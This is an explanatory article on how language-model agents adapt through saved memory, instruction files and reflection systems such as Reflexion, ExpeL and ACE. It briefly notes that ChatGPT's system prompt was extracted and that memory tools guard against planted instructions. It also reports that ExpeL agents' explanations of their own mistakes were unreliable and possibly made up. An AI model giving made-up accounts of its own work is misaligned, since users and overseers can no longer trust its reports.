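# Written Memory and Updated Instructions as a Way for Language-Model Agents to Adapt

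## What does it mean for an agent to adapt without changing its weights?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can answer questions and also take actions, such as searching a folder, editing a file, or sending a message. Many agents keep written memory, which is text that the agent or its user saves in one session and the software shows to the model in a later one. This text can change how the agent works for a particular person without changing the model's weights.

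Suppose an agent prepares a weekly sales report for an office in London. In the first week it writes 3 April 2026 as 04/03/2026, in the American order. The user asks for the day first, so the agent fixes the report and adds a line to a file: "In reports, write dates as DD/MM/YYYY." A week later the user opens a new session and asks for the next report. The software loads the file, and the model reads the line together with the request and writes the date as 10/04/2026. Nobody has trained the model between the two reports, so its weights are the same. If the user deleted the line, the third report could well go back to the American order.

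### Weights, context and sessions

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes them.

The context window is the text that the model can read at one time, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, calls it a "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text in the training data. The window normally starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. The conversation follows, along with any files the agent opens and whatever its tools return.

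A session is one continuous stretch of work, and by default what happens in it does not carry over to the next. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model loses everything specific to a session when the session ends or the context window fills up. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, starts every session with a fresh context window. It carries knowledge between sessions through instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections.

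Within a session, a model can learn a new pattern from the text in its context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) defines this in-context learning as adaptation to a new task at the time of use, from a few demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Written memory depends entirely on this ability. A saved line about dates, for example, has an effect only because a model that reads it tends to follow it.

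There is a sense in which even this resembles a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that running a model with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different weights in one type of layer. The core of the algebra is short. Let W be the weights of such a layer, let x be the input it receives when the context is absent, and let y be the input it receives when the context is present. The layer computes Wy in the second case. The same result comes from the input x if one adds to W the correction

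ΔW = W(y − x)xᵀ / |x|²

because ΔW times x is exactly W(y − x). The correction depends on both the context and the current input, however, so it is different at every step, and it is gone as soon as the context is gone. The stored weights never move. To get the same effect next week, someone has to supply the same text again.

### Reading, acting and writing

The whole arrangement fits in two formulas. Let s be the situation the agent faces: the user's request, plus whatever the tools have returned so far. Let m be the written memory, and let R be the rule that picks which part of m the model gets to read. The agent then takes action a with probability

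π(a | s, R(m, s); θ)

where θ stands for the weights and π, the policy, is the model's way of turning what it reads into actions. Once the episode is over (one task, say, from request to result), an update rule U combines the old memory with e, the record of what happened and of any feedback:

m′ = U(m, e)

The next episode begins with m′ in place of m, and with the same weights θ. Fine-tuning instead leaves m unchanged and replaces θ with new weights.

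Several recent papers use versions of this scheme with different notation. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, adds the agent's current goals to the policy. *MoM* (2026) calls the two rules Read and Update, and runs Update on the completed record of each task, including the outcome. In these formulas, "the agent" and "the model" are different things. The model is a fixed function of the text it receives. The agent's behaviour in situation s also depends on m, so it can change when m does. *Memento-Skills* (2026) makes this point about its own system, in which a frozen model reads from and writes to a growing library of skills. Cao and colleagues call the resulting behaviour the agent's effective policy. In their example, which is similar to the London office case, an agent fails because it used the wrong date format in a call to another program. A separate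 process examines the record and writes down a lesson, which the agent reads when a similar task comes up.

Because π gives probabilities, a stored line makes an action more likely but does not guarantee it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats instruction files as context and does not enforce them. To be certain an action is blocked, a user has to install a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool.

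If the memory is one page long, the reading rule R can simply return all of it. With thousands of items, the agent needs retrieval, which means selecting the stored items that seem relevant to the present task. Software commonly does this by turning each item and the current request into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then taking the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) therefore uses separate notation for the whole store and the retrieved part. The distinction matters because an item that R fails to select has no influence on that step, however good it is. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some systems read memory once, at the start of a task, while others keep going back to it. *MoM* points out that a relevant item may no longer be correct, since newer evidence may have replaced it.

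Retrieval-augmented generation, a standard technique for question answering, is older than agent memory. It has a model look things up in documents that other people maintain. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two by the source of the text, because an agent's memory holds the products of its own work and the feedback on it. They concede that the distinction is no longer sharp, and some systems are now called both.

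Most of the difficulty is in the writing rule, U. Du stresses that U should do more than append records. It should also summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete. Suppose the London user later says that reports for the Tokyo office should put the year first. Appending this would leave the agent with two conflicting rules, and overwriting the old rule would lose the format for London. The right update is an exception for Tokyo, which takes some judgement about what the user meant. Another difficulty is deciding how much evidence a rule needs. In Du's example, the user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February before the three records become one general preference, whereas the London agent wrote its rule after a single remark. Waiting protects against turning a one-off request into a habit, but the user has to make two more corrections.

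Du borrows a standard for an ideal memory from the theory of decisions under partial information: it should summarize the past well enough that the full history would add nothing to the choice of the next action. Cao and colleagues have a similar aim, which is to keep the text that carries the most information about future tasks within a size limit. These are goals more than procedures, since the agent doesn't know the future tasks when it writes. In the system that Cao and colleagues describe, a background process has to estimate which details will be useful later. Errors can also compound, because what the agent writes affects its actions, and those actions supply the material for the next update. Du warns that one bad entry can therefore do damage for many steps.

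One reason to leave θ unchanged is the expense and complexity of repeated weight updates, which *Memento-Skills* says is why most agents use frozen models. Another is that new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls notoriously tricky, with some evidence that it may be worse in larger models. A change of weights also usually affects every user. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, observes that developers could in principle train a small set of extra weights for each user but mostly train for the agent as a whole, while they commonly keep separate text for each user, team or organisation. (Chase writes for LangChain, which sells tools for building agents of this kind.) People can also read and edit text. The London user can open the file and edit the line about dates, which would not be possible if the preference were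 spread over billions of weights.

### Facts, episodes and instructions

People use the word memory for several kinds of content, and the differences affect what an agent can learn. Some entries are facts about the user. *MemMachine* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, gives the examples of working in financial services and preferring vegetarian restaurants. Other entries record past episodes. In an example from Cao and colleagues' paper, an agent ran out of computer memory while opening a 5-gigabyte file with one software library and succeeded with another. Still others are instructions on how to work, such as the steps for processing a return, a checklist for before sending a report, or the rule about dates. Researchers usually call these semantic, episodic and procedural memory, terms from the psychology of human memory.

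Records are bulky and chronological, facts are short and looked up one at a time, and instructions have to be retrieved when a similar task comes up. Given these differences, *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues for separate but linked stores, because in a single searchable store the many old records crowd out the few facts that matter.

An entry stored as a fact can also work as an instruction. Du files "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" under semantic memory, as a fact, and Cao and colleagues do the same with a user's requirement that all database queries go to read-only copies. Yet an agent that reads either entry is supposed to act on it every time. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* notes that one episode can also produce both kinds of entry: the correction in London yields a fact (this office writes the day first) and a guideline (check the date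 format before sending). It is more useful to classify entries by what they do. An entry that guides how the agent acts in every relevant session is a standing instruction, whichever store it is in.

Standing instructions matter most for adaptation. A fact about restaurants helps only with restaurant bookings, while an instruction such as "run the tests before reporting that a change works" changes how the agent does every programming task. A mistaken instruction affects just as many tasks. Records of past episodes affect behavior less directly, because the agent must work out what follows from them each time it reads them, whereas an instruction already states the conclusion in a form the user can check. An agent can also remember a person well without ever getting better at its work. *MemMachine* keeps profiles and past conversations, but its published version has no procedural memory.

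### Whether this counts as continual learning

Researchers traditionally used the term continual learning for the problem of preventing catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose its skill at one task after training on another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that this definition is too narrow for deployed language models and instead defines continual learning as growing competence as the world changes. The new definition doesn't specify where the learning must happen. In the paper's test protocol, an update may alter weights, edit a system prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing.

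The protocol also lets experimenters measure forgetting exactly. The learner goes through a series of tasks, and after each one the experimenters test it on all of them. Backward transfer is the average change in its scores on earlier tasks, measured from just after it learned each task to the end of the series. If the learner scored 70% on task A just after learning it and 60% at the end, task A contributes −10 points. Forward transfer compares the learner's score on a task it has not reached yet with the original model's score, which shows whether earlier lessons help with new work. Both measures are as easy to compute for an agent that updates a text file as for a retrained network.

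Most people who speak of continual learning still mean updates to the weights, according to Chase, who wants the term to cover the surrounding program and the stored text as well. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) uses an equally broad definition, in which an agent is a continual learner if it receives persistent updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. The updates may go to the weights, the context window, a store of memories, the program that calls the model, or the tools. An agent's effectiveness as a continual learner depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities, and how well it preserves the abilities it already had. The paper distinguishes forgetting, in which a new update overwrites something older, from the loss of a lesson when the session resets, which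 means the lesson was never persistent.

By this definition, as Subramani and colleagues note, the instruction files of today's coding agents are already an early form of continual learning. The researchers treat a file that a human edits as a weaker case because human effort is scarce and slow. An agent falls somewhere in between if it gets advice after a failure and writes it down when told to.

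The agent in London meets this low threshold with one line of text. It does only modestly on the other criteria, because it updates only when somebody complains and it learned only a rule about dates. A new human assistant, corrected once, might also have checked the currency symbols and the paper size. Researchers disagree about whether text can ever support learning that broad, and many would reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights.

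## How do deployed assistants store what they learn and bring it back?

Where the London user's line about dates is stored depends on the product. ChatGPT and Claude keep what they remember in the user's account, while coding agents such as Claude Code keep it in text files on the user's own computer. Either the user or the model may write the text. Products also differ in how much of it the model reads at the start of a new session.

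### ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory

A ChatGPT user can type the date rule into custom instructions, which are direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* contrasts these with memory, which ChatGPT builds from conversations and other sources. ChatGPT, not the user, usually chooses the wording of a memory.

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory feature twice. In the 2024 version, the model wrote short notes, called saved memories, during a conversation. In *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, a collection from his weblog, Simon Willison described how he found the mechanism that February by getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt. The prompt listed a tool named "bio", and whatever the model sent to this tool appeared in its context in later conversations. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its June 2026 redesign,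 the model relied on strong cues to save anything, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the notes went stale.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. At first it only supplemented saved memories, because it did not work well enough alone. The June 2026 version is meant to replace them. It draws on many conversations to produce one body of memory and revises that text as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway food, and ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore.

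OpenAI reports that dreaming does better on the company's own tests of recalling facts and staying current. It also cut the computing needed to serve free accounts by a factor of about five, which made a wider release practical.

ChatGPT looks for context when this seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's whole history before every reply. Depending on the plan and region, it can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user can read a summary of what it remembers and correct it by typing changes or highlighting a passage to edit. Some replies include a list of the chats or memories that contributed to them. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out and that the list may not show every influence on a reply, so a user cannot be sure of seeing all the text that the model read.

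To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where the information first appeared, and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a detail but leaves the original source in place.

Memory that is continually rewritten works better for travel plans than for exact rules. On a help page, OpenAI advises using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, since details drawn from past chats can change. In a thread on the company's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained that the new summary had disrupted a list of saved memories that worked as "a lightweight configuration layer". This is only one person's experience, but the London date rule is the same kind of entry. Users can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers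 the option.

### Claude's memory, from a summary to topics

In September 2025, Claude started each chat without any history. If the user asked about earlier work, the model called one of two search tools, and the call appeared in the conversation. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's automatic loading because he could see what was entering the context. Anthropic soon also added a memory summary of the user's chats, at first for business customers. The software updates this summary every 24 hours and supplies it to each new chat outside a project. The user can edit it directly or ask Claude to change it.

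In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that it had replaced the summary with a list of short files, one per topic, for everyone except a few organisations. Claude writes to these files during the conversation, so if a deadline changes in one chat, the next chat has the new date. Users can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings. Someone whose company has changed its name can correct it in one file, and later conversations will use the new name. The same topics are available in Claude Cowork, where users hand over whole tasks, when it runs in the cloud.

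Projects have separate memories, which keeps one client's formatting rules out of another client's reports. Claude can still search old chats on paid plans. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a chat does not delete the topics Claude wrote from it. Under the older design, deleting a chat also removed its content from the summary.

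Because this memory is text, people can move it between companies' products. Anthropic's import feature is mostly a prompt asking the old assistant to list every stored memory and instruction word for word. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts separate entries. In *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Anthropic calls the feature experimental and cautions that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

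### Files for coding agents

A programmer usually runs a coding agent inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Claude Code looks there for its plain-text instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* suggests adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when users retype a correction from the previous session.

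There can be several such files. An organisation can install one for all its staff, a programmer can keep a personal one that applies to all their projects, and a team can share one through the repository. At the start of a session, Claude Code joins them into one text, with the broadest first, so the model reads the project's rules after the programmer's personal ones. Files in subfolders load later, when Claude reads something in those folders. In long sessions, the software has to compress the conversation to make room. It then rereads the main project file from disk, so the instructions in that file survive, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can be lost.

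Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses files named AGENTS.md in much the same way. It reads a personal file first, then any in the project's folders, from the top folder down to the one where the user started it. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that files nearer the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the combined text, which has a default limit of 32 KiB. If a folder also contains a file named AGENTS.override.md, Codex ignores the AGENTS.md beside it. Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md by itself, but a one-line import in CLAUDE.md lets both agents share instructions.

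People can have an agent edit these files too. OpenAI's *Customization*, another page of the Codex documentation, recommends adding any feedback a reviewer has given more than once. The reviewer can comment on a proposed code change and ask Codex to add the feedback to AGENTS.md.

Claude Code keeps the notes it writes for itself in a separate folder on the user's machine. They cover the user's role and preferences, corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions, and where to find outside information. Each note has its own file, and an index file, MEMORY.md, has one line for each note. When a session starts, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens individual notes only when it needs them. If the index grows past the limit, the software returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the rest would not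 be loaded in the next session. The open-source agent OpenClaw also keeps a plain-text MEMORY.md.

If the London user told Claude Code to remember the date rule, Claude Code would save it in these notes. To put the rule in CLAUDE.md instead, the user would have to name that file in the request or edit it by hand. A team can share CLAUDE.md through the repository, but the notes stay on one machine. Codex has a similar feature, which was off by default at launch. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md and treat the agent's own memories as a helpful extra. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an add-on that lets Codex write memories from captures of the user's screen.

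A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as compiling the weekly sales report. Claude Code loads it only when the user calls for it or when the model judges it relevant to the request. This saves space, but the model may fail to recognise when the skill is needed. For rules about particular files, the user can list file patterns at the top of a rule, and the software automatically loads that rule when Claude reads a matching file. Anthropic recommends moving long procedures into skills and keeping CLAUDE.md for what every session needs. Following that advice, the steps for the sales report would go into a skill, and the date rule would stay in CLAUDE.md if it applied to all the user's work.

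| Written memory | Who writes it, and when | Location | What the model gets at the start | How the user changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions | The user, at any time | ChatGPT account | The instructions | Rewrite them |
| ChatGPT memory (2026) | A background process, from past chats | ChatGPT account | Details that seem relevant | Correct the summary; delete the sources |
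| Claude memory (2026) | Claude, during a chat | Claude account | Context from saved topics | Edit or delete topics, or ask Claude |
| CLAUDE.md | People, or Claude on request | Project, personal or company folders | Full text of the files that apply | Edit the file |
| AGENTS.md in Codex | People, or Codex on request | Personal and project folders | Combined text, up to 32 KiB by default | Edit the file |
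| Claude Code's own notes | Claude, while working | A folder on the user's machine | Up to 200 lines or 25 KB of the index | Edit or delete the files |

### Loading everything, searching, or keeping a profile

Loading the whole text every time is the simplest way to make sure that the model sees a standing instruction. This works for a page or two, but longer files take up more context and Claude follows them less reliably, so Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. Instructions can also contradict each other. Those in later files get some priority, but the software does not remove the earlier ones, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

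Search can cover years of conversations, since only the results take up space, but it can also miss relevant information. If the London user mentioned the date format while discussing an invoice, a search for "weekly sales report" may not find the remark, and the agent would have no sign that anything was missing. OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering for Personalization* argues more broadly that retrieval depends too much on phrasing, overlooks temporary exceptions, and treats an old statement and its replacement as two loosely related documents.

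The guide proposes a structured user profile instead, with rules for settling conflicts. Its example is a travel agent, which has to apply the same facts to flights, hotels and insurance. The profile has fixed fields, such as seat preference, loyalty status and visas, which the company can fill from its own records. Next to it is a list of short notes for things that don't fit a field, such as a liking for central neighbourhoods. Each note has a date and a few keywords. At the start of a session, the software puts the profile and the notes into the system prompt together with an order of precedence:

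1. The user's latest message overrides everything else.
2. Notes about the current trip override general notes.
3. Between two notes in the same list, the more recent one applies.

The agent should ask a question only when a memory would make a real difference to the booking and the user's intention is unclear.

OpenAI's argument is persuasive for travel, where a developer can predict that an agent will need a seat preference, although the guide offers no measurements comparing the approaches. But nobody could list every field needed by an assistant that writes reports one day and plans a holiday the next. The guide ties the shape of the memory to the use case, and even its travel agent needs free-form notes.

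Selection is a problem for those notes too. The guide's sample code loads only the six most recently updated general notes into the prompt. Its fictional traveller starts with five and adds a sixth about vegetarian meals. A seventh would push out the note about his preference for high floors, last updated in February 2023, even if he still felt just as strongly about it.

### One trip with a window seat

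The traveller's profile and a general note from June 2024 both record that he usually wants an aisle seat. He asks for a flight to Paris, and some messages later says he would like a window seat this time because he wants to sleep.

The agent calls a tool that saves a note for the current session: "This trip only: prefers a window seat to sleep." It tells the user that it will look for a window seat on this trip. The general note about aisle seats is still in the system prompt, but under the precedence rules it is a default that the new request overrides. The session note matters most in a long conversation. In the example, the software keeps only the user's last 20 turns. Once it starts cutting older ones, it adds the session notes to the system prompt so that the request for a window seat is not lost.

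After the session, a smaller model merges the session notes into the general list. Its instructions are to remove duplicates, settle conflicts by date, and drop anything marked with phrases such as "this time" or "this trip". In the guide's sample run, the model adds the note about vegetarian meals to the general list and drops the note about the window seat. On the traveller's next trip, the agent defaults to an aisle seat again. If he had said "from now on", the agent's instructions would have allowed it to change the default.

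OpenAI calls this merging step the most error-prone part of the process, and its code shows how it could go wrong. The smaller model has to return its list in a strict format, and if the software cannot parse the reply, it adds every session note to the general list unchanged. The window note would then load on the next trip, when "this trip" would mean a different flight. Because that note would be more recent than the one about aisle seats, the agent could well book a window seat.

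If the traveller did want a lasting change and said "from now on, book me a window seat", the merging step would update the notes but not the profile, where the seat field would still be set to aisle. OpenAI suggests adding a rule that tells the agent to treat the user's new value as the latest information. A developer could also have the software update the field, so that the notes and profile don't contradict each other.

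### Telling the agent what to save

The travel agent has strict instructions about what to write down. A note must be likely to stay true, unless the agent marks it as applying only to the current trip. It must also affect a booking, and the user must have stated or confirmed it. The tool's description forbids saving guesses. It also forbids saving rules for the agent, partly because someone could attack it by planting instructions. The agent could save the London user's correction as "Prefers dates with the day first", but "Always write dates as DD/MM/YYYY" would probably count as a rule.

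LangChain takes a more permissive approach in Deep Agents, its toolkit for building agents. Under the memory prompt, the agent should save feedback on its work and statements about how it should behave, such as "always do X". The agent edits its memory files with the same tool it uses for other files. It should save promptly, usually in the same turn, but finish any necessary investigation first. If the user interrupts an action to correct it, the agent should update its memory before trying the action again.

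The prompt is unusual in asking for reasons. When the user says that something is better or worse, the agent should "capture WHY and encode it as a pattern", and it should look for the principle behind a correction as well as the mistake itself. Suppose the London user explains that colleagues read 04/03/2026 as 4 March. An agent that saved only the correction would write "use DD/MM/YYYY". An agent that also saved the reason might add that readers in London take the first number as the day. It would then have reason to use another format in Tokyo, or to spell out the month in a report that goes to both offices.

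Looking for principles can also lead an agent to guess. In one of the prompt's examples, a user receives some Python code and asks for the same thing in JavaScript. The agent immediately saves that the user prefers JavaScript for code examples about LangChain's software. That may be right, but the user may have needed JavaScript only this once, and under the same prompt the agent should not save one-time requests. Under OpenAI's travel rules, the agent would have had to wait until the user stated or confirmed the preference.

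LangChain limits the damage from a bad entry by telling the agent to treat memory as reference material that may be outdated, wrong or written by somebody else. When memory conflicts with the user's message or with evidence the agent can check, the agent should trust those over memory. This helps when the agent can notice a conflict. But if the user next asks for a code example without naming a language, nothing in the request contradicts the saved preference for JavaScript, so the agent will probably use it.

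## How does an agent turn feedback into better instructions?

In LangChain's Deep Agents, the model that does the work also decides, in the middle of a conversation, what a correction means and how to word the note. Researchers have tried making this a separate step, called reflection, in which a model reads the record of a finished task and writes a lesson. They measure on test tasks whether the lessons raise the score. Each system uses a different update rule U in the notation m′ = U(m, e). The systems differ mainly in how much information about success or failure the record e contains, and in how much of the old memory m the model rewrites each time.

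### Reflexion and ExpeL

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent write about each failure before trying the same task again. The Actor does the task, and the Evaluator scores the attempt, often only as success or failure. A third component, Self-Reflection, reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the Actor reads on its next attempt.

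One example comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. It reflects that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

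Reflection helped only when the agent had some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of 50 hard programming problems. It solved 68% when it used reflection and wrote tests for its own code, but only 52% when it used reflection without tests, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful changes. Weak tests also lowered scores. On an easier set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and the system scored slightly below plain GPT-4.

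Reflexion kept at most three reflections, all about the task in hand. A note that the lamp is on desk 1 has no value in another house. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, wanted lessons that would carry over to new tasks. Their agent first practises on training tasks, using Reflexion's retries. GPT-4 then reads pairs of attempts, one failed and one successful, at the same task, as well as groups of successes at different tasks. From these it builds a numbered list of general rules, using four operations:

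- ADD puts a new rule on the list with a count of two.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE raises the count of a rule by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers it by one, and the software deletes any rule whose count reaches zero.

A new rule stays on the list after one bad judgement but is removed after a second in a row. The agent gets a single attempt at each new task, and it first reads the whole list and records of similar tasks it completed.

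With GPT-3.5 as the acting model, success rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the rules but not the old records, success was 50% on ALFWorld and 36% on HotpotQA. One rule was to consider what an item is normally used for when searching for it, after which the agent looked for a pan on the stove before trying the drawers. Some of the learning also transferred to a fact-checking task, where success rose from 63% to 70% after GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA rules to it.

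With rules that Zhao and colleagues wrote by hand after studying its mistakes, the agent scored only 32% on HotpotQA. When GPT-4 wrote the rules from the agent's reflections as well as the records of its attempts, the score was 29%, almost as low as with no rules. The agent's explanations of its mistakes were therefore not reliable either, and the researchers suspect that some were made up. When a model compares a failed attempt with a successful one, it can check its explanation of the failure against the success.

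### Dynamic Cheatsheet

ExpeL learns in a practice period and then stops. A deployed assistant has to learn while it works, usually without anyone marking its answers. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tested a method for this situation, which they first released in 2025. For each question, the system goes through three steps:

1. **Answer.** The model reads the question together with its current notes, the cheatsheet, and writes an answer.
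2. **Judge.** The same model, under a different prompt, decides whether the answer seems correct and whether the method would be useful again.
3. **Revise.** It writes out a new version of the notes, in which it can add a method, correct an entry or drop one.

If xᵢ is the question, Mᵢ the notes and yᵢ the answer, then

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where Gen is the model answering and Cur is the model acting as curator of the notes. Cur is the update rule U with very little to go on, since it receives the question and the answer but no outcome. In a second version, the system first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, revises the notes in light of them, and only then answers.

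The table gives the percentage of correct answers on several tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that non-experts often miss. In Game of 24, the solver must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24.

| Test and model | Plain prompt | Full instructions, empty notes | Notes | Notes with retrieval |
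|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

The most dramatic result, on the Game of 24 test, came from reusing one short program. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote Python code that tries every combination, then saved it in its notes and used it for almost every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its notes never contained a method worth reusing.

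Suzgun and colleagues report that Claude's accuracy on AIME more than doubled compared with the plain prompt, but half of the improvement on the 2024 exam came from using a fuller prompt without notes. That prompt also told the model how to use Python. The notes themselves added 13 percentage points, or four of the 30 questions.

Smaller models gained little. GPT-4o-mini solved too few problems, so it filled its notes with flawed methods. DeepSeek R1 and o1, early reasoning models that write out long solutions, also showed small or inconsistent gains. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may curate their notes better.

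### Context collapse

The third step of Dynamic Cheatsheet requires the model to rewrite all its notes after every question. Suzgun and colleagues saw the model abbreviate them, for example by writing "Previous content [...] preserved" in place of the content itself. The software saves only what the model writes, so such an update erases the old notes.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case from running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (the pieces of words that models read), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, about a short paragraph, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

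The paper calls this context collapse. The figures come from one run, but the risk applies to any system that has a model rewrite its entire memory. A fluent, accurate summary can still omit the details that made the notes useful. A single such rewrite can destroy the work of 60 steps unless the software has kept a copy.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Zhang and colleagues designed their own system, ACE, so that no model rewrites the whole memory. The memory is a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short text, and counts of how often it has been helpful or harmful. An entry might begin "ctx-00263, helpful = 1, harmful = 0" and continue with a strategy, a fact about an app, or a common mistake.

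The same model plays three roles, each with its own prompt. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and indicates which entries it used. The Reflector reads the attempt and any available feedback, such as error messages, test results or the correct answer. It works out why the attempt went wrong, states a lesson, and labels the entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can go over its diagnosis up to five times. The Curator then compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

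Ordinary code then gives the new entry an identifier, inserts it in the right section and updates the counters. The old entries keep their exact wording, because no model has to reproduce them. To remove duplicates, the code compares the meanings of entries with the same technique used in retrieval, and merges those that are very close. It can do this after each addition, or wait until the playbook no longer fits in the context window. It can also remove entries that are old or that the counters mark as harmful.

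An example in ACE's prompts shows what a useful lesson looks like. The agent has to add up the money a user has sent to roommates. It guesses who the roommates are from words such as "rent" in the payment descriptions, and gets 79 instead of 1,068. The Reflector finds that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. The Curator turns this into a more general entry, which tells the agent to identify people from the contacts app and never guess from payment descriptions. That entry would also help with a request about relatives or colleagues.

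In the published prompts, the Curator's only operation is ADD. This protects good entries from careless editing but also prevents the Curator from fixing bad ones. An entry that is half right stays as it is until the software merges or prunes it. ExpeL's EDIT operation would let the model correct the wording, at the risk of losing information from that one rule.

### GEPA, which evolves whole prompts

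Unlike ACE, *GEPA* (2025) treats the entire prompt as one thing to improve. The system runs some tasks, reviews the records, proposes a new version of the prompt, and tests it. It keeps a varied group of the best candidates, called a Pareto frontier, in which no prompt is beaten by another on every task. It can then combine lessons from prompts that do well on different tasks. In the paper's experiments, GEPA learned faster than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, and achieved higher final scores even when GRPO had 24,000 attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, by 12 points on AIME 2025.

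Testing gives GEPA some protection against context collapse, since a rewrite that lost essential details would probably score badly and be discarded. ACE adds an entry first and uses the counters later to judge whether it helped. But on AppWorld, the tests accounted for about two thirds of the text the model read while GEPA was learning. GEPA took about 15 hours to learn from the training tasks, while ACE took under three.

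ACE costs more to use once the learning is over, because the model has to read a long playbook with every task. On AppWorld, the model read more than twice as much text per task with ACE's playbook as with GEPA's prompt. But providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1, this discount reduced the cost of input by 83%.

They also criticise GEPA for brevity bias, the tendency of prompt optimisers to settle on short, general advice. Part of the prompt that GEPA produced for AppWorld was also too specific. Under a heading about organising files, it told the agent to put files from March in a folder for Rome, files from April in one for Santorini, and the rest in one for Berlin. These details evidently come from a single training task and would not suit another user who wanted files sorted by month.

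### How much ACE gained, and from what feedback

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, for all three roles. They covered AppWorld and two finance tasks. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it uses financial formulas to calculate a result.

ACE learned in two ways. In the first, it built its playbook on training tasks, then kept the playbook fixed during a separate test. In the second, it updated the playbook during the test, after answering each question. The second way is closer to how a deployed assistant would learn. The figures below are percentages.

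| Method | Correct answers available? | AppWorld average | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
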